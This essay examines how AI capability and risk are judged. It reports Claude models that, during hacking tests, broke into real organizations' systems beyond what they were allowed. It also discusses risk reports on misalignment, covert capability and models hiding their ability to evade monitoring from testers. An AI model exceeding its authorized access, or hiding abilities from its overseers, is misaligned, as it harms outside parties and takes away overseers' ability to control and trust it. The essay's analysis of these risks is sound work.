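A model's skills and errors can also combine to cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. The models could do damage only because they were skilled at hacking, but they might have done none if they had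 reliably noticed that their targets were real and stopped.

In one of these incidents, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 mistook a real computer for a simulated one. The following month, Claude Opus 4.6 answered the car wash question correctly in all ten of Opper's repeated runs, recognizing that the car has to be at the car wash. Anyone who treated that question as a general test of whether a system grasps its situation would have been wrong about the January incident, which mattered more.

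Anthropic searched for these incidents much more thoroughly than people who collect screenshots of funny failures do. It found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed some transcripts that contained a fourth. It then scanned about 481 million and found no others as serious. Unlike the screenshots, these totals include transcripts in which nothing went wrong. They still don't give a rate for everyday use, because many of the transcripts presumably gave the model no outside system to break into, and the hacking tests ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models.

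Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and weren't evidence of misaligned goals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, lists the letter among the complaints of Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, and notes that Anthropic later walked it back. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the company could have handled the matter better.

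This is close to the reaction Alexander described in 2024, when he suggested that the details make any alarming behavior seem boring. The configuration error explains how the models reached the internet, and what the testers had told them may explain why they mistook real systems for simulated ones. But a legislator would have good reason to ask how many signs that the systems were real a model would need before it stopped, and neither explanation answers that.

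The skeptics are right that a system that fails easy questions can still be dangerous. But that doesn't make the risks from careless systems the same as those from very capable ones, and some precautions help with only one of them. A hospital can catch many careless errors by having a person check each answer, but this offers less protection against a system that is good at getting past checks. Making models more capable may reduce careless errors while increasing the harm they could do if someone misused them or if they pursued goals of their own.

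### From one success to a coming disaster

The alarming argument starts from a success, such as explaining a joke, the criterion that impressed Hinton. It also needs four premises:

- The system did something that seemed to require understanding.
- Nothing could do that without broad understanding.
- A system with broad understanding has the abilities needed to cause a catastrophe, or soon will.
- People won't be able to stop it from using them.

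The claim that nothing could do it without broad understanding is Dennett's quick-probe assumption, which failed for the pronoun puzzles. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, gives a reason to expect such failures. Nobody knows in advance how much thinking a task requires or how easy it is to cheat at. The first impressive tasks machines manage will therefore tend to be those for which people most overestimated the thinking required. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, people mostly learned that a machine could play chess without general methods.

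Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat leading players at the board game Go. It used fairly general techniques, so he took its success as a sign that existing methods would go further than he had expected. By the same standard, the wide range of tasks that language models can do is better evidence of general ability than success at any one task, because companies didn't build separate programs for jokes, riddles and code.

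Even a system with broad understanding may not have enough of any particular ability to do great harm. PaLM could explain some jokes in 2022, but that was no reason to think it could break encryption. A single success also gives no rate of progress, so it isn't enough to predict that a system will be dangerous soon. Whether people could stop a system depends on what it is trying to do, what it has access to and who is watching it, and asking it to explain a joke doesn't test any of these.

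Wrongly treating a harmless system as dangerous may delay a useful product, while wrongly treating a dangerous one as harmless could be irreversible. This difference is a good reason to take precautions against an unlikely disaster, and someone might use it to defend the alarming argument. But it is just as good a reason without the joke, and high stakes don't make the joke better evidence.

### Waiting for a clear sign

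Many people who accept that AI may become dangerous would prefer to wait for a clear sign that the danger is close before acting. Yudkowsky argues in his essay that no such sign will come.

Yudkowsky starts with a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone responded to the smoke 75 percent of the time. When two actors pretended not to care about it, a student responded only 10 percent of the time. People in a group look to one another to see whether there is an emergency, while everyone tries to look calm. Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door. But the alarm solves this problem because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has, so nobody feels foolish for leaving.

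He then describes a conference panel on which most of the well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. From the audience, he asked them for "the least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, one panelist suggested a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. Another named Winograd schemas. A recent result on these had been between 50 and 60 percent, and the panelist was confident that no technique would reach 80 or 90 percent within the two years.

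When Yudkowsky published the essay, about one of the panelist's two years remained, and a new paper had already reported scores of up to 70 percent. The paper probably used a different set of questions, because the best score on the standard set was still below 70 percent in 2018. The panelist seems to have been right, but not by much, since a program passed 90 percent in 2019.

The puzzles would have made a poor warning sign in any case. Their designers came about as close as anyone to defining such a sign in advance, but after machines passed, some of them decided that passing didn't mean what they had thought. That was largely fair, but Yudkowsky expected people to reinterpret every sign this way, because they can always argue that the task was easier than it looked.

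The silence interested him more than the answers. If the panelists knew enough to rule out AGI for decades, he thought, they should have had a list of much easier things to rule out for two years. This isn't quite fair, because he had asked for the *least* impressive thing they could rule out, which is bound to be close to the limit of what they were sure about. Someone can be certain that nobody will run a three-minute mile in the next ten years and still hesitate to name the slowest time that nobody will beat in the next two.

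A 2017 survey gives Yudkowsky better support. Its 352 respondents were presenters at AI conferences. One group estimated when there would be a 50 percent chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined answer was 121 years. Another group, chosen at random, answered a very similar question about every task, and their answer was 44 years. Yudkowsky concludes that the respondents had no means of estimating the numbers they gave. Part of the gap may have another cause, because the first group had already answered questions about a series of particular jobs and may have wanted their final answer to fit the others. Even so, the gap is too large to put much confidence in either number.

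The essay also gives examples of experts who didn't see a breakthrough coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. But a forecaster can reason well and still be surprised. Someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 should always expect to need 20 more rolls, even just before the 1 appears. If breakthroughs arrive similarly, a good forecaster might also keep giving the same estimate until one happens. That supports Yudkowsky's claim that there will be little warning, but it makes the forecasters look less foolish.

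Some of what Yudkowsky expected now looks doubtful. He predicted that the heads of major AI groups would still be dismissing fears of catastrophe when AGI was almost ready. Whether or not it is almost ready now, in November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI publicly called for limits on AI's abilities. Yudkowsky also assumed that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. Models have since passed for human in conversation without any agreement that they are AGIs, so he too expected a conversation test to show more than it could.

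Another objection is that fire alarms work partly because schools hold fire drills. A somewhat arbitrary sign might still be useful if everyone had agreed beforehand what to do when it appeared. AI companies have tried something like this by writing safety policies that call for extra precautions when a model crosses certain thresholds, but it is difficult to establish whether a model has crossed one.

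### Risk assessments that depend on what models can't do

Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, assesses the risks from the company's own models, including misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues that this risk is low, and its first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as being able to act without their overseers noticing. One of the limitations it lists is that those capabilities may be stronger than it believes.

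METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training were good. They weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They describe the review as relatively lightweight because it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing.

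In both the review and the reassuring argument about "strawberry", the conclusion that a system is safe rests on what it can't do. But serious harm from a misaligned model would depend on the abilities the review covers, not on counting letters. Such reasoning is sound as long as the harm requires the missing ability and the testers would have found that ability if it were there.

Both conditions become harder to meet as models improve. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's assessment, notes that Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". It also kept its rating for the risk that AI will automate research at "low", but with less confidence. Its best tests of that ability had saturated, meaning models did so well that the results no longer showed the models' limits.

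METR had the same problem when it tested Mythos 5. Its 38 tasks included too few hard ones to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

METR's reviews of automated research show how this affects a threshold. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's previous assessment didn't adequately support its claim of very low risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models. In November, in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

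The threshold was designed to work as an alarm, but specialists with access to unpublished data could say only that it had plausibly been crossed. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the signs will always be open to argument. It is weaker evidence for his view that people won't act on them, because a company can take precautions when a crossing is plausible, without waiting for proof.

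Governments have a practical reason to care why a risk is low. If safeguards keep it low, an inspector can check that they still work. If it is low because the models can't do certain things, the assessment may not hold for the next model, so somebody has to measure what that model can do before people rely on it.

### Limiting AI by its perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for AI companies to adopt common limits, with perplexity as a shared metric that doesn't depend on any particular question (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). A week later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman argued more broadly for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wanted companies to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability,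 according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model reads a passage it hasn't seen before and, at each point, gives a probability to every token that might come next. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came at point *i*, then over *N* tokens

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_N)

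and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely options. Lower is better. Researchers also call log-perplexity "loss", and they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

As a measure of progress, perplexity avoids several problems with informal tests. It averages over a huge number of small predictions, so one odd mistake hardly affects it, and nobody has to judge whether an answer shows understanding. OpenAI tested 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from its own code. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156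 a year after that, or seven times as fast. Assuming natural logarithms, perplexity itself fell by about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

They date the change to February 2026, when people began sharing the car wash question. By this measure, progress sped up just as many people were concluding from a chatbot's mistake that AI wasn't very intelligent.

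Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's openness, published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The main one is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

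The table gives some figures from Kaplan's reply, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary. The last column is Anthropic's index of overall capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, although o1 is a reasoning model and scores far higher on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than GPT-4o, o1 and o3, but ranks below both o1 and o3 on the index. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, although their index scores rise from 130 to 140. A limit based on loss alone would have treated GPT-4o and o1 as equally capable. In this one case, even the strawberry question distinguished them better, since GPT-4o often got it wrong and o1-preview, an early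 version of o1, got it right.

Kaplan also objected that a company can shift the score by changing how it trains a model or how it formats the test. Companies normally want their models to do well on a test, but a limit would give them a reason to want a worse score. A company that had reached the limit might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which wouldn't count toward it, and Kaplan thinks that could be more dangerous. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for results, and models sometimes earn the reward in ways their developers didn't want.

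Supporters of the proposal can reply that the alternatives also have faults. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, considers perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who was unsure that it was exactly the right metric but thought it much better than limiting computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using it more efficiently.

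The two companies' positions are closer than their exchange might suggest. Kaplan says Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", which each company would promise not to cross until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to track several things directly, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The ability to evade monitoring is the most closely related to the harm both companies say they want to prevent. It may also be the hardest to measure, because a model that was good at it could hide the ability from its testers.
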